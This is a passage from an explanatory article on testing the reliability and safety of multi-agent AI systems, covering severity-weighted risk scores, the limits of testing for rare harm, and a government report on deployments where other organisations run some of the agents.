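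Success rates also treat all failures alike. Both Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues use a standard formula from engineering:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation.

Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. By this measure, a system that makes a minor billing error in 8% of runs has the same risk, 0.02, as one that exposes private data in 2% of runs. Few companies would consider the two systems equally acceptable. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results on other measures can't hide rare but serious harm.

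Rare harm is also hard to rule out by testing. If 100 independent runs produce no severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A company that needs a much lower rate has to limit what the agents can do, for example by requiring a person's approval for payments. An agent should also get credit for stopping to ask for help when it lacks information, because Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour.

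### When other organisations run some of the agents

The procedure works only if the tester controls the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, considers what changes when the tester lacks that control. It distinguishes three kinds of deployment: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

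A company in the first position can carry out all seven steps. But if a hotel chain owned the lodging worker in the Lisbon example, the travel company couldn't keep that agent's model fixed between runs or read its full trace, and would need permission to send the agent damaged messages. The travel company could test its own agents against a simulated hotel agent, but the results would depend on how realistic the simulation was. On the open internet, it might not know which other agents its own agents would interact with.

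Reid and colleagues' framework helps an organisation work out which risks it can control, who can act on the others, and whether to deploy at all. The testing procedure estimates how often a particular system fails and how serious the consequences are. An organisation needs both, and the framework is the better place to start because it shows which agents a test must cover.

The two also define the problem differently. Reid and colleagues concentrate on failures that arise from interactions between agents and treat the failures of single agents as background. A test of a working system has to count both, since either kind can leave a traveller locked out of an apartment. Comparison with the solo baseline then helps to show how many of the failures come from working as a team. Nobody yet has an equally good method for deployments that span more than one organisation, and the Australian report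 lists evaluating multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.
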